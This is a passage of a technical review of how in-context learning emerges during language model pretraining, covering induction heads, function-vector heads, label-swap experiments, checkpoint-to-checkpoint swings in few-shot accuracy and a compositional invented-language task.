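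Translation depended more specifically on whether the corpus paired Korean sentences with their English equivalents. About 2.5% of the posts in KiN are questions about English, and these often contain such pairs. KiN scored 6.81 BLEU on translation into English, the best of the seven single sources and slightly above the 6.15 of the model trained on everything. Similar vocabulary did not reliably predict the score, since Modu shares many of its common nouns with the translation test set but reached only 1.21.

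### Perplexity across corpora and within one run

Shin and colleagues found that a model's perplexity did not reliably predict its few-shot scores, so perplexity could not replace few-shot tests for choosing a corpus. They measured it on 10,000 examples from each of the seven sources, using the same tokenizer for every model. Among the models trained on a single source, the Cafe model had the second-lowest perplexity and the KiN model the third-lowest, but both failed on classification and KorQuAD. The Modu model had the fifth-lowest and did well. Among the models trained on mixtures, the one trained on Cafe and News had a lower perplexity than the one trained on KiN and Ency (154 against 165) but also a lower KorQuAD score (9 against 42).

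The mismatch between perplexity and few-shot score varies by task. I'll measure it by the correlation between the seven single-source models' perplexity ranking and their few-shot ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation is 0.07 for headlines, 0.61 for reading comprehension (KorQuAD), 0.68 for film reviews and about 0.8 for translation in both directions. With seven models, a correlation has to be around 0.8 to stand out clearly from chance. Perplexity thus predicts translation scores to some extent, film review and reading comprehension scores perhaps a little, and headline scores not at all.

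Part of the explanation is that a model can lower its average perplexity on the seven sources by covering vocabulary and style broadly. Most of the tokens in that text have nothing to do with reading a list of examples, so a model could lose the ability to use demonstrations, or never gain it, with little effect on the average.

Perplexity is a much better guide to few-shot performance when the corpus stays the same. Shin and colleagues followed the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on all sources through its 72,000 steps, and its few-shot scores on all the tasks improved as its perplexity fell.

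## When in training do models begin to learn from their context?

Curves of few-shot scores and perplexity, like HyperCLOVA's, don't show what changes inside a model. Other researchers have examined the insides of transformers at many points in training and found a short period, usually within the first few billion tokens, when the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Induction heads form in the same period.

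### How an induction head works

An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives each position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers together continue a repeated pattern. Take these six tokens:

```
Position:   1     2        3      4    5      6
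Token:      Ms    Okafor   paid   .    Then   Ms
```

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. Position 2 then holds "Okafor" and a record that "Ms" came before it.
2. At position 6, the induction head compares the current token, "Ms", with these records. Position 2 matches, so it gets most of the weight.
3. The induction head copies the token at position 2, which raises the probability of "Okafor" as the next token.

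A standard transformer needs at least two layers for this, because the induction head depends on the output of the earlier head.

To find induction heads, researchers give the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, they measure how much attention each head gives to the token that followed the current one the first time. The tokens are random so that the model can't complete familiar phrases from memory.

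Literal copying is only part of what a few-shot prompt requires. In the film-review prompt from the first section, an induction head could supply the opening parenthesis that follows every review, but it could not work out whether the new review is positive. Olsson and colleagues therefore propose that in larger models these heads also match tokens that are similar but not identical. In their 13-billion-parameter model, they tested one head on short lines that each paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number indicating which of the four combinations it was. Just before the number, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination. Another head matched words across languages, and both could also copy random sequences. These hand-picked examples show that such heads exist, but not how much of a model's few-shot ability depends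 on them.

### The in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues measured the use of context in ordinary text, without tasks or demonstrations. Their in-context learning score is

score = (loss at the 500th token of the context) − (loss at the 50th token)

averaged over many texts. The score is negative if the extra context helps. At −0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average, since e^0.4 is 1.49.

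"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training, with one run per model. It measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of the context than at the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it grew to about 0.4 nats, and it hardly changed after that. In a separate series of small models, the change came between about 1 and 3 billion tokens. For the large models, it took up perhaps 1 or 2% of training. The change also appeared as a small bump in the overall loss curve. Models with only one layer never went through it.

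The timing is much less certain for the large models. Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next, so the window is about as wide as the gap between two snapshots. A more gradual change within that gap would look just as sudden. The small models had 200 evenly spaced snapshots and still changed abruptly.

After the change, the score was nearly the same for every model with more than one layer, from tiny ones up to 13 billion parameters. Models with the same score can still differ in how well they predict with a long context, because the score measures only the change in loss between two positions. If a small model's loss falls from 3.4 nats at the 50th token to 3.0 at the 500th, and a large model's falls from 2.4 to 2.0, both score −0.4, but the large model predicts better at both positions. In the real models,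 the larger ones gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of the context, which the score leaves out. Olsson and colleagues also found little variation with model size when they used other pairs of positions.

### Do induction heads cause the change?

Induction heads formed in the same window as the improvement in the score, in models of many sizes and on two different datasets. That is only a correlation, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. A head decides where to put its weight by comparing the current token with a vector, called a key, at each position. In the altered models, the key at position j became a mixture of two neighbouring keys:

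k′ⱼ = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁

Each head learned its own value of s, between 0 and 1. Each position then carried information about the token before it, so an induction head no longer needed an earlier layer to supply it. With this alteration, one-layer models did go through the change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

The most direct evidence comes from ablation, or disabling a head in a trained model. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score. Results are harder to interpret in small models that also have MLP layers, which process each position separately, because these layers can interact with the heads. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, and they rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as medium and correlational.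 They also consider the possibility that models instead learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effects of disabling induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The two smaller models then predicted synthetic token sequences no better than chance, while the largest did much worse than before but still beat chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. Using repeated patterns directly helps predict these sequences, so the result may not apply to ordinary few-shot tasks.

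It is hard to prevent induction heads from forming. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that when the weights of induction heads were reset partway through training, the model formed more of them than it would have otherwise. When their typical attention pattern was penalized instead, some models still learned to repeat random sequences by reading the information from a neighbouring position. A model can therefore learn to copy without heads that fit the usual definition.

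### Why the loss should fall with context

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that a model trained well on next-token prediction has to get better as its context grows. For each position ℓ in the context, there is a lowest possible average loss,

h(ℓ) = average of −ln Q(token ℓ | tokens 1 to ℓ − 1)

where Q is the true probability in the training text. If the statistics of the text don't depend on position, h(ℓ) can never rise with ℓ. At the 500th token, a predictor could ignore all but the last 49 tokens and do as well as at the 50th, so the other 450 can only help. Training minimizes the sum of the losses over all positions, and that sum is lowest when the loss at every position equals h(ℓ). A perfectly trained model's loss must therefore fall with context wherever the earlier text is informative.

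Their simplest example for induction heads has two kinds of text, one in which the name after "Mr." is always Dursley and one in which it is always Wonka. If both are equally common, the best possible loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the first time the name appears and zero after that. Transformers trained on such text showed the same kind of bump in their loss curves as real language models. A recurrent network, which has no attention heads, showed it too, so a bump in the loss is not by itself evidence of induction heads.

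The argument may also partly explain why models of different sizes have similar scores. A perfect predictor's score would be h(500) − h(50), which depends only on the text. But real models are imperfect and their losses differ a lot, so it remains unclear why they all end up near 0.4 nats. The theory also covers only text that resembles the training data, which excludes prompts with unfamiliar tasks, and it does not predict the token count at which the improvement should come.

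### Predicting when induction heads form

For the timing, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula with just two inputs: the batch size B, which is the number of sequences per training step, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens per sequence. Induction heads begin to form after U steps, or N tokens:

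U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

N = U × B × C = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

with T = e^13.26, or about 574,000. They defined the starting point as the end of the flat stretch in the strongest head's score on the repeated random sequences.

The fit covers 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained 29 of these themselves, on up to 350 million parameters and 1 billion tokens of web text. The other six belong to Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from very early in training. Model size had no detectable effect. For six of the settings, they trained three models each from different random starting points, which allows a comparison with the formula:

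| Batch size | Context size | Steps, observed | Tokens, observed | Tokens, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million | 16 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 million | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million | 60 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million | 170 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million | 407 million |

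The correlation between predicted and observed token counts is 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy because both counts depend on batch size (B) and context size (C). The observed count is the number of steps times B times C. On models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in the logarithm of the number of steps, which is still good for such a simple formula.

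Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps before induction heads start to form by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%, so the heads don't require a fixed amount of text. The models in the table all learned from the same kind of text, yet some processed 20 times as many tokens as others before the heads started to form. A figure such as "in-context learning begins at 2 billion tokens" therefore reflects the training setup as much as the need for data.

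Olsson and colleagues' models provide another check on the formula. Their small models processed about a million tokens per step with a context of 8,192, which implies a batch of 128 sequences. For these values, the formula gives about 370 million tokens, but they observed the change between 1 and 3 billion. One reason may be that their learning rate increased until 1.5 billion tokens. Their context was also four times longer than any used to fit the formula, and Aoyama and colleagues suspect that very long contexts delay induction heads because the right token becomes harder to find.

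The text must also contain enough repetition. Aoyama and colleagues vary how often a token repeats one already in the context (frequency) and how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before (reliability). In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of these, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5. In 60 models trained on generated text, reliability mattered more. With a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed at a reliability of 0.3 or more but not at 0.2. With a reliability of 0.1, they didn't form even when 90% of tokens were repeats.

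Forming induction heads early does not guarantee a better model. In models trained on 1 billion tokens with a context length of 1,024 tokens, increasing the batch size from 4 to 64 made the heads form after fewer steps and lowered the final loss. Increasing it beyond 64 raised the final loss.

### Which patterns Pythia models learn, and when

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested Pythia checkpoints on tasks that require the model to use its context. The models trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or about 300 billion tokens in total. The simplest task was to copy from a sequence of random tokens after part of it reappeared. The others added complications, such as putting gaps in the sequence or requiring knowledge from pretraining.

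| Step | Tokens processed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.1 billion | Almost no copying, even of common tokens |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | Copying works for common tokens, much less for rare ones |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 4 to 8 billion | The gap between common and rare tokens shrinks |
| 20,000 | 42 billion | The remaining dependence on token frequency stabilizes |
| Up to 143,000 | 300 billion | Translation of single words improves gradually until late in the run |

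The jump in copying between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens fits the formula, which predicts that induction heads start to form in these models at about 820 million tokens. Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so the improvement may have been more gradual than it looks. The probability of the correct token also jumped, so the improvement isn't simply a result of all-or-nothing scoring.

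By the end of training, all the models with at least 410 million parameters copied ten-token patterns of common words with 98.6 to 99.9% accuracy, but they did worse with rare tokens. Niu and colleagues estimated how common a token is from its number in the tokenizer's vocabulary, because the tokenizer builds common strings first and gives them lower numbers. The correlation between this number and copying accuracy was about −0.95 when copying first appeared and settled near −0.7. The vocabulary number is a rough measure of frequency, but the pattern held at every model size. The copying rule is only approximately true of trained language models, although Olsson and colleagues had written that it applies "regardless of what A and B are".

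Small complications made the tasks much harder, even for the largest model, which had 12 billion parameters. When Niu and colleagues inserted ten random tokens into a ten-token pattern, and ten different ones into its repeat, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 70.7%. In another task, each demonstration showed four random words followed by one of them, always from the same position. The model was right 90.1% of the time when the answer was the last word but only 22.4% when it was the second, which is no better than picking one of the four at random. Accuracy on easier and harder versions of the same task tended to rise and fall together during training, and the gaps between them remained.

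In the hardest task, the prompt contradicted real-world knowledge. For example, the model was told that Canada's capital would be Berlin if Canada and Germany swapped capitals, and it had to name Germany's. Scores fluctuated heavily throughout training and showed no sudden improvement.

### Heads that represent the task

Models learn to copy early in training, so something else must account for later improvements in few-shot scores. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task shown in the demonstrations. To find function-vector heads, researchers first record a head's average output on prompts that correctly demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer shows the task,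 and replace the head's output with the recorded average. The head's function-vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer.

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the two scores are correlated, so disabling the strongest induction heads also removes some that carry information about the task. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads of one type while keeping the strongest of the other.

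On 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each, disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, and the effect was greater in larger models. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. But induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens in all but the smallest models, although their lead shrank with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, both types mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy, which may help explain why early work on small models gave induction heads such a large role.

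This comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the selection method picks heads that improve few-shot answers. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by selecting heads on one set of tasks and testing them on another. Their result is good evidence that the in-context learning score and few-shot accuracy depend on largely different heads. It doesn't show that induction heads are unnecessary during training, because they only ablated heads in finished models.

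In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and then levelled off or weakened slightly. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and strengthened until the end of the run. These timings are approximate because Yin and Steinhardt used only eight checkpoints. Many of the later function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that developed in the opposite direction. Induction may therefore help function-vector heads form, but nobody has tested this by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still appear. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports that the direct contribution of heads that favour copying also fell in OLMo-2-7B, from a peak of 0.71 nats at 9 billion tokens to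 less than 0.10 by 336 billion.

Few-shot accuracy in Pythia began to rise when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads were detectable, and kept rising gradually throughout training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also reports that ten-shot scores on 19 tasks improved during training. By contrast, the in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues' models was close to its final value by 5 billion tokens. These results are compatible because the in-context learning score is the average difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of ordinary text, so an improvement that lowers both losses equally leaves it unchanged. A model that learns more facts or vocabulary can therefore answer more few-shot questions without any change in that score.

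Some of the later rise in few-shot accuracy may therefore come from knowledge that would also have raised zero-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt tracked accuracy only with ten demonstrations, so their curves don't show whether the gain over zero-shot accuracy grew.

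## How do classification scores grow, with familiar labels and with new ones?

In classification, researchers can separate task recognition from task learning by changing the labels in the demonstrations. If the label for good films is "positive", a model can often succeed just by recognizing the task as sentiment analysis, which appeared many times in its pretraining data. If the label is "#", the model has to learn from the demonstrations what "#" means.

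### Four kinds of labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, compared correct, random and abstract labels. Other researchers also use flipped labels, where each label changes places with its opposite. With the film reviews from the first section, the prompts would differ like this:

| Review | Correct | Random | Abstract | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
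| The jokes are stale and the plot drags. | negative | positive | @ | positive |
| I laughed all the way home. | positive | positive | # | negative |
| Two hours of my life, gone. | negative | negative | @ | positive |
| A quiet film with a wonderful ending. (right answer) | positive | positive | # | negative |

A model that relies only on task recognition uses the reviews and the set of labels but ignores which label goes with which review. Its answers would stay the same if someone shuffled the labels among the reviews. For demonstrations with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, and a new input x,

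p(y | x, pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ)) = p(y | x, all xᵢ, all yᵢ)

Scores with random labels measure task recognition, because on average the input-label pairs carry no information, while scores with abstract labels measure task learning. Pan and colleagues drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for each test example, because even neutral symbols have associations from pretraining ("0", for example, tends to suggest a negative label).

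One study tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points, and accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. With abstract labels, accuracy rose as models got larger and as demonstrations were added. On a test of whether tweets are hateful, the largest GPT-3 model scored 56% with 8 randomly labelled demonstrations and 57% with 32. With abstract labels, its score rose from 55% with 8 demonstrations to 64% with 32.

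Neither score measures only one ability. In a two-class task, about half of the random labels are wrong, and a model that learns from its demonstrations will learn from the wrong ones too, so better task learning can lower the random-label score. A model could also solve an abstract-label prompt by noticing that "#" stands for "positive" and then using what it already knows about sentiment. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that one could call this an advanced form of task recognition.

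Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how finished models with 3 to 4 billion parameters handle arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar":

1. Attention heads in the middle layers read each demonstration's sentence and record its class at the position of the label that follows.
2. When the model reaches the new sentence, heads in later layers look for labels whose recorded class matches the class of that sentence.
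3. These heads copy the matching labels, which raises the probability of the right answer.

The later heads resemble induction heads, but they match classes instead of identical tokens. In checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model family, the ability to copy a repeated label appeared first and the ability to match classes last. The 1-billion-parameter version never developed the matching heads or learned the task. Scores with abstract labels should therefore start to rise later in training than simple copying appears, and in some models not at all.

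### Eleven models, checkpoint by checkpoint

Pan and colleagues varied the model and the number of demonstrations but not the amount of pretraining. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked scores on the same 16 datasets through training. They used 16 demonstrations per prompt, 1,000 test examples per dataset and five random seeds. The 11 models were six sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and MiniCPM-2B, Baichuan2-7B, Amber-7B, CrystalCoder-7B and OLMo-7B. They tested 16 evenly spaced checkpoints and the final version of each model. They used the same bare layout for every kind of label, whereas Pan and colleagues had included phrases such as "The sentiment is" with correct and random labels only.

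The scores fluctuated a lot as they rose, and the random-label and abstract-label scores often moved in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues call this competition between task recognition and task learning. They count a step between two checkpoints as competition if one score rises and the other falls, both by more than 1 point. The intensity is then

intensity = points lost by the falling score / points gained by the rising score

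If the random-label score gains 4 points while the abstract-label score loses 2, the intensity is 0.5. If the random-label score instead loses 4 points while the abstract-label score gains 2, the intensity is 2. It is 0 in steps without competition.

The two curves moved in opposite directions, which counts as competition, in 6 of 16 steps each for Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B and in 9 of 16 for MiniCPM-2B. This is weak evidence of a conflict, since two curves that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. The frequency also depends on the spacing of the checkpoints. With 32 checkpoints instead of 8, it rose from 13% to 53% for Pythia-6.9B but fell from 63% to 38% for MiniCPM-2B.

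Even where the opposite movements are real, they can occur without one ability growing at the expense of the other. A checkpoint that follows its demonstrations more closely than the previous one did will do better with abstract labels, where the demonstrations are right, and worse with random labels, where many are wrong. This would count as competition under the formula, even if the model were just as good at recognizing the task as before.

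Models with more intense average competition tended to finish with lower scores on correct labels. The correlation was −0.59, which Wang and colleagues describe as strong. Even with all 11 models, a correlation has to be about 0.60 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Model size could also explain much of the correlation. Six of the models belong to the Pythia family, in which the larger ones generally had less competition and the largest also scored highest. MiniCPM-2B and CrystalCoder-7B did not fit the pattern. Within a run, however, the correct-label score tended to rise during competing steps, doing so in 78% of them for MiniCPM-2B and 57% for Amber-7B.

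To study the amount of text, Wang and colleagues compared models of similar size from different developers. These are the models' final scores with correct labels, averaged over the 16 datasets:

| Model | Tokens processed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.3 trillion | 45.4% |
| MiniCPM-2B | over 1 trillion | 50.1% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.3 trillion | 50.2% |
| Amber-7B | 1.3 trillion | 50.1% |
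| OLMo-7B | more than Amber-7B | 52.1% |

Chance on this mix of two-way to six-way tasks is roughly 40%, so none of these models did very well. Amber-7B processed more than four times as much text as Pythia-6.9B and finished with practically the same score, so doubling the text twice does not always improve scores with familiar labels. Similarly, HyperCLOVA's film-review score barely changed between 56 and 150 billion unique tokens. MiniCPM-2B beat Pythia-2.8B by almost 5 points, but its developers added high-quality labelled data in a second stage of training. Its score fluctuated late in the first stage without rising, then began to rise again in the second, so the new kind of text may explain its lead.

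In both groups of models, competition came later in training when the corpus was larger. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger corpus takes longer to memorize, which delays task recognition. The comparison can't establish this, because models from different developers differ in much more than the amount of text.

Their last experiment is better evidence that the two abilities peak at different times. They combined the predictions of two Pythia-1B checkpoints, the one that did best with random labels and the one that did best with abstract labels. The pair scored 56.3%, compared with 44.6% for Pythia-1B on its own and 55.7% for CrystalCoder-7B, the best single model. Two randomly chosen checkpoints reached 52.7%, so most of the gain came from combining predictions. Choosing the best checkpoint for each ability added the remaining 3.6 points.

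### Stable scores and sudden swings

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of newer models trained on far more text. The models were OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 and 70 billion. They were trained on 9 to 90 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla ratio recommends. All the checkpoints come from the main stage of pretraining, in which the text was in random order, so a planned change in the data can't explain differences between them.

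On ten ordinary few-shot datasets, covering sentiment, topics, mathematical word problems and factual questions, scores were stable throughout pretraining. The same models behaved very differently when the demonstrations conflicted with familiar meanings or contained a misleading pattern. On eight datasets with flipped labels and 24 to 100 demonstrations per prompt, accuracy swung up and down between neighbouring checkpoints. On IMDB film reviews, the smaller models consistently kept to the familiar meanings of "positive" and "negative", while the larger ones often followed the prompt.

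The largest reported swing was in arithmetic. Each prompt contained 32 solved problems whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 32, followed by a new problem such as 68 − 62. The right answer is 6, but continuing the sequence gives 33. Wen and colleagues checked which answer the model assigned the higher probability. OLMo-3-32B got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. These checkpoints are each 20 billion tokens apart, less than 1% of the tokens the model had processed by then. With 494 test problems, sampling error is under 2 percentage points.

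The model scored 0% because it chose the next number in the sequence every time, which was consistent with every demonstration. This does not mean that it could no longer subtract. Small transformers can gradually lose in-context learning as training continues, but this model returned to its earlier score after another 20 billion tokens.

Fully trained models can also be very sensitive to such patterns. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six models eight descriptions all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced labels. For the largest model, Qwen3-8B, changing one of the eight labels to "dog" raised accuracy from 0% to 42%. A small change in how strongly a model responds to a pattern could plausibly have a similarly large effect on accuracy.

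Wen and colleagues considered three simpler explanations for the swings:

- **Noise in the tests.** This should also affect ordinary datasets, but scores on those were stable.
- **All-or-nothing scoring.** Accuracy can make a gradual change look sudden. The swings remained when they plotted the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers instead.
- **Instability in the optimization.** Each training step might push the model back and forth. They loaded an OLMo-3-32B checkpoint and trained it for one more step, but its answers hardly changed, even with a large learning rate.

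The third check is the weakest. One step is a tiny part of a 20-billion-token interval, so the weights could still drift back and forth more slowly. When Wen and colleagues averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints, the swings shrank but did not disappear. Slow drift may therefore explain some of the effect, though probably not all of it.

The first check has a limit too, because ordinary prompts are much less sensitive to changes in the model. Gao and Gao measured how far the right label led the wrong one, in nats, when the labels were ordinary words. For Qwen3-4B the lead was 5.4 nats. About 2.9 of these came from following the demonstrations and 2.5 from the meaning of the words. With flipped labels the meaning of the words counts against the right answer, so the lead is only 2.9 − 2.5 = 0.4 nats. Now suppose that further training weakened the effect of the demonstrations by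 1 nat:

| Labels | Lead before (probability of the right label) | Lead after (probability of the right label) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5.4 nats (99.5%) | 4.4 nats (98.8%) |
| Flipped | 0.4 nats (60%) | −0.6 nats (35%) |

The percentages compare only the two labels, and real prompts vary around these averages. But the same change that reverses a typical answer when labels are flipped is barely noticeable when they are familiar. A model's score on familiar labels can therefore stay flat even as its reliance on the demonstrations changes greatly.

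This explains why swings would show up mainly on conflicting prompts, but not why the balance shifts so far within 20 billion tokens. Wen and colleagues think it shifts because general mechanisms compete for the model's limited capacity with shallow ones it learned early, and the text in each stretch of training determines which win. They present this as a way of thinking about the swings and did not test whether capacity is the cause.

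A small experiment tested the role of the text by continuing to train an OLMo-3-32B checkpoint on parts of its pretraining data that had earlier coincided with good or bad results on the arithmetic test. Each selection moved the score in the expected direction and kept it there, while randomly chosen text led to more swings. So the choice of text can control the score. It is still puzzling that the text would have this effect in the original run, where the random order should have made any two stretches of 20 billion tokens very similar.

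The swings also don't coincide across tests. With flipped labels, checkpoint scores on SST-2 and IMDB, both collections of film reviews, had a correlation of only 0.43, and the correlation between sentiment and topic datasets was close to zero. Some checkpoints were still better than others overall. Wen and colleagues picked one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on most of their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly, and gave both the same further training in mathematics. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%, so the differences evidently also matter outside prompts designed to mislead.

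*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports an earlier sign of this instability. OLMo 2's accuracy on a translation prompt oscillated wildly during training when the last line used an unfamiliar marker. The order in which models first learn simple tasks is much more regular. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that this order is similar across model families, with a correlation of 0.83 between Pythia-12B and OLMo-2-7B over about 100 tasks.

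### Learning an invented language from the prompt

Flipped labels set the prompt against what the model already knows. *From Copying to Composition* avoids this conflict by using invented words, so that the model has to combine definitions it can find only in the prompt. This is a shortened prompt of the same kind, with different words:

```
In this language:
small tovik = tovik-en
big ralm = ralm-os
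one pirt = pirt-ua
many selk = selk-im
small one brod = brod-en-ua
small many fesk = fesk-en-im
big one nalt = nalt-os-ua
big many durv =
```

The first four lines define endings for "small", "big", "one" and "many". The next three show how the endings combine, but none combines "big" with "many". A model that applies the definitions answers "durv-os-im". A model that copies the ending from the closest example, "big one nalt", answers "durv-os-ua". The other two options are "durv-en-im" and "durv-en-ua", so chance accuracy is 25%. The real prompts have two lines of each type in random order, and the words and endings change every time.

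The team also found that the answer depends more on the closest example in Pythia-2.8B and more on the question in Qwen3-8B. They blocked the model's attention to certain tokens at the point where it answers, and recorded how much this changed the right answer's lead over the copied one. In Pythia-2.8B, the copied answer normally leads by 2.1 nats, but blocking the closest example's ending puts the right one ahead by 2.6. In Qwen3-8B, the right answer normally leads by 8.9 nats, but blocking the word in the question that corresponds to "many" puts the copied one ahead by 1.5.

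During pretraining, OLMo-2-7B went from the first kind of behaviour to the second:

| Ability | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| Copies the new word correctly (85% of prompts) | 11 billion |
| Applies a definition of the first ending (70%) | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations that the prompt shows (50%) | 224 billion |
| Applies a definition of the second ending (70%) | 338 billion |
| The question controls the answer more than the closest example does | 336 to 630 billion |
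| Chooses the missing combination from four options (above 25%) | 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing combination without options (15%) | 3.6 trillion |

The model could do each part of the task by about 340 billion tokens, but it needed more than a trillion further tokens before it chose the right combination more often than chance. Its accuracy then rose by about 20 percentage points per doubling of training tokens, reaching 53% at 3.9 trillion.

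Most of the dates mark where a fitted curve crosses a threshold, so they depend on the threshold chosen. They also vary between prompt sets. With 320 new prompts, the model passed chance at 1.8 trillion tokens instead of 1.5 trillion, although the switch in control again fell between 336 and 630 billion. Changing the form of the task made a much larger difference. When the team replaced the word endings with short codes, OLMo-2-7B passed chance at 143 billion tokens and wrote the missing combination at 131 billion. The question gained control at about the same time, so the order in the table does not hold for codes.

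Testing a model's answers can also make an ability seem to appear later than it did. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and Iacob (2026) examined the last part of the model, which turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token. In Pythia, this part reorganized at 0.4 to 1.1% of training, or about 1 to 3 billion tokens. By then, the internal states contained information about tasks that the answers didn't yet reflect. This delay matters most for abilities that appear very early, such as copying.

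OLMo-2-7B is not typical. Of the sixteen other released models tested in *From Copying to Composition*, only four ranked the right combination first on at least half of the prompts: Marin-8B (88%), Comma-v0.1-1T (87%), SmolLM3-3B (85%) and OLMo-3-7B (83%). Apertus-8B reached 42%. The other eleven scored between 1% and 17%, which is far enough below chance to show that they were biased toward one of the wrong answers, usually the copied one.

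The team followed some of these models and several older ones through their checkpoints. Seven of the 17 runs ended above chance. The table lists those seven and three that did not. Each token count is for the first tested checkpoint above 25%, which can come somewhat later than the fitted date.

| Run | First checkpoint above chance |
|---|---|
| Comma-v0.1-1T | 0.8 trillion |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.3 trillion |
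| OLMo-2-7B | 1.7 trillion |
| OLMo-7B (April 2024 version) | 2.0 trillion |
| OLMo-2-13B | 2.5 trillion |
| Marin-8B | 2.7 trillion or earlier |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.1 trillion |
| Pythia-12B | not by 0.3 trillion |
| Amber-7B | not by 1.3 trillion |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | not by 5 trillion |

Training on many tokens is not enough. OLMoE, a mixture of experts with about 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion, still failed after 5 trillion tokens, six times as many as Comma needed. Pythia-12B may have stopped training too early, since it processed fewer tokens than any successful run needed. In every successful run with early enough checkpoints, the question first became the main influence on the model's answer at or before the checkpoint where the model passed chance. This shift briefly reversed in OLMo-2-13B. In the older OLMo-7B, the balance of influence stayed close to even until 2.3 trillion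 tokens, by which point the model had already passed chance.

A small amount of suitable text can replace a very large amount of ordinary text. After 2.1 trillion tokens, a SmolLM2-1.7B checkpoint almost never wrote the missing combination. The team continued its training with 3% of the text replaced by synthetic documents that contain definitions of endings, followed by prompts to combine them. The model then wrote the right form on 56% of prompts after 50 million tokens and on 99% after 1 billion. Only about 1.5 million of the first 50 million tokens came from the synthetic documents. Real passages that define a term and later use it had no such effect.

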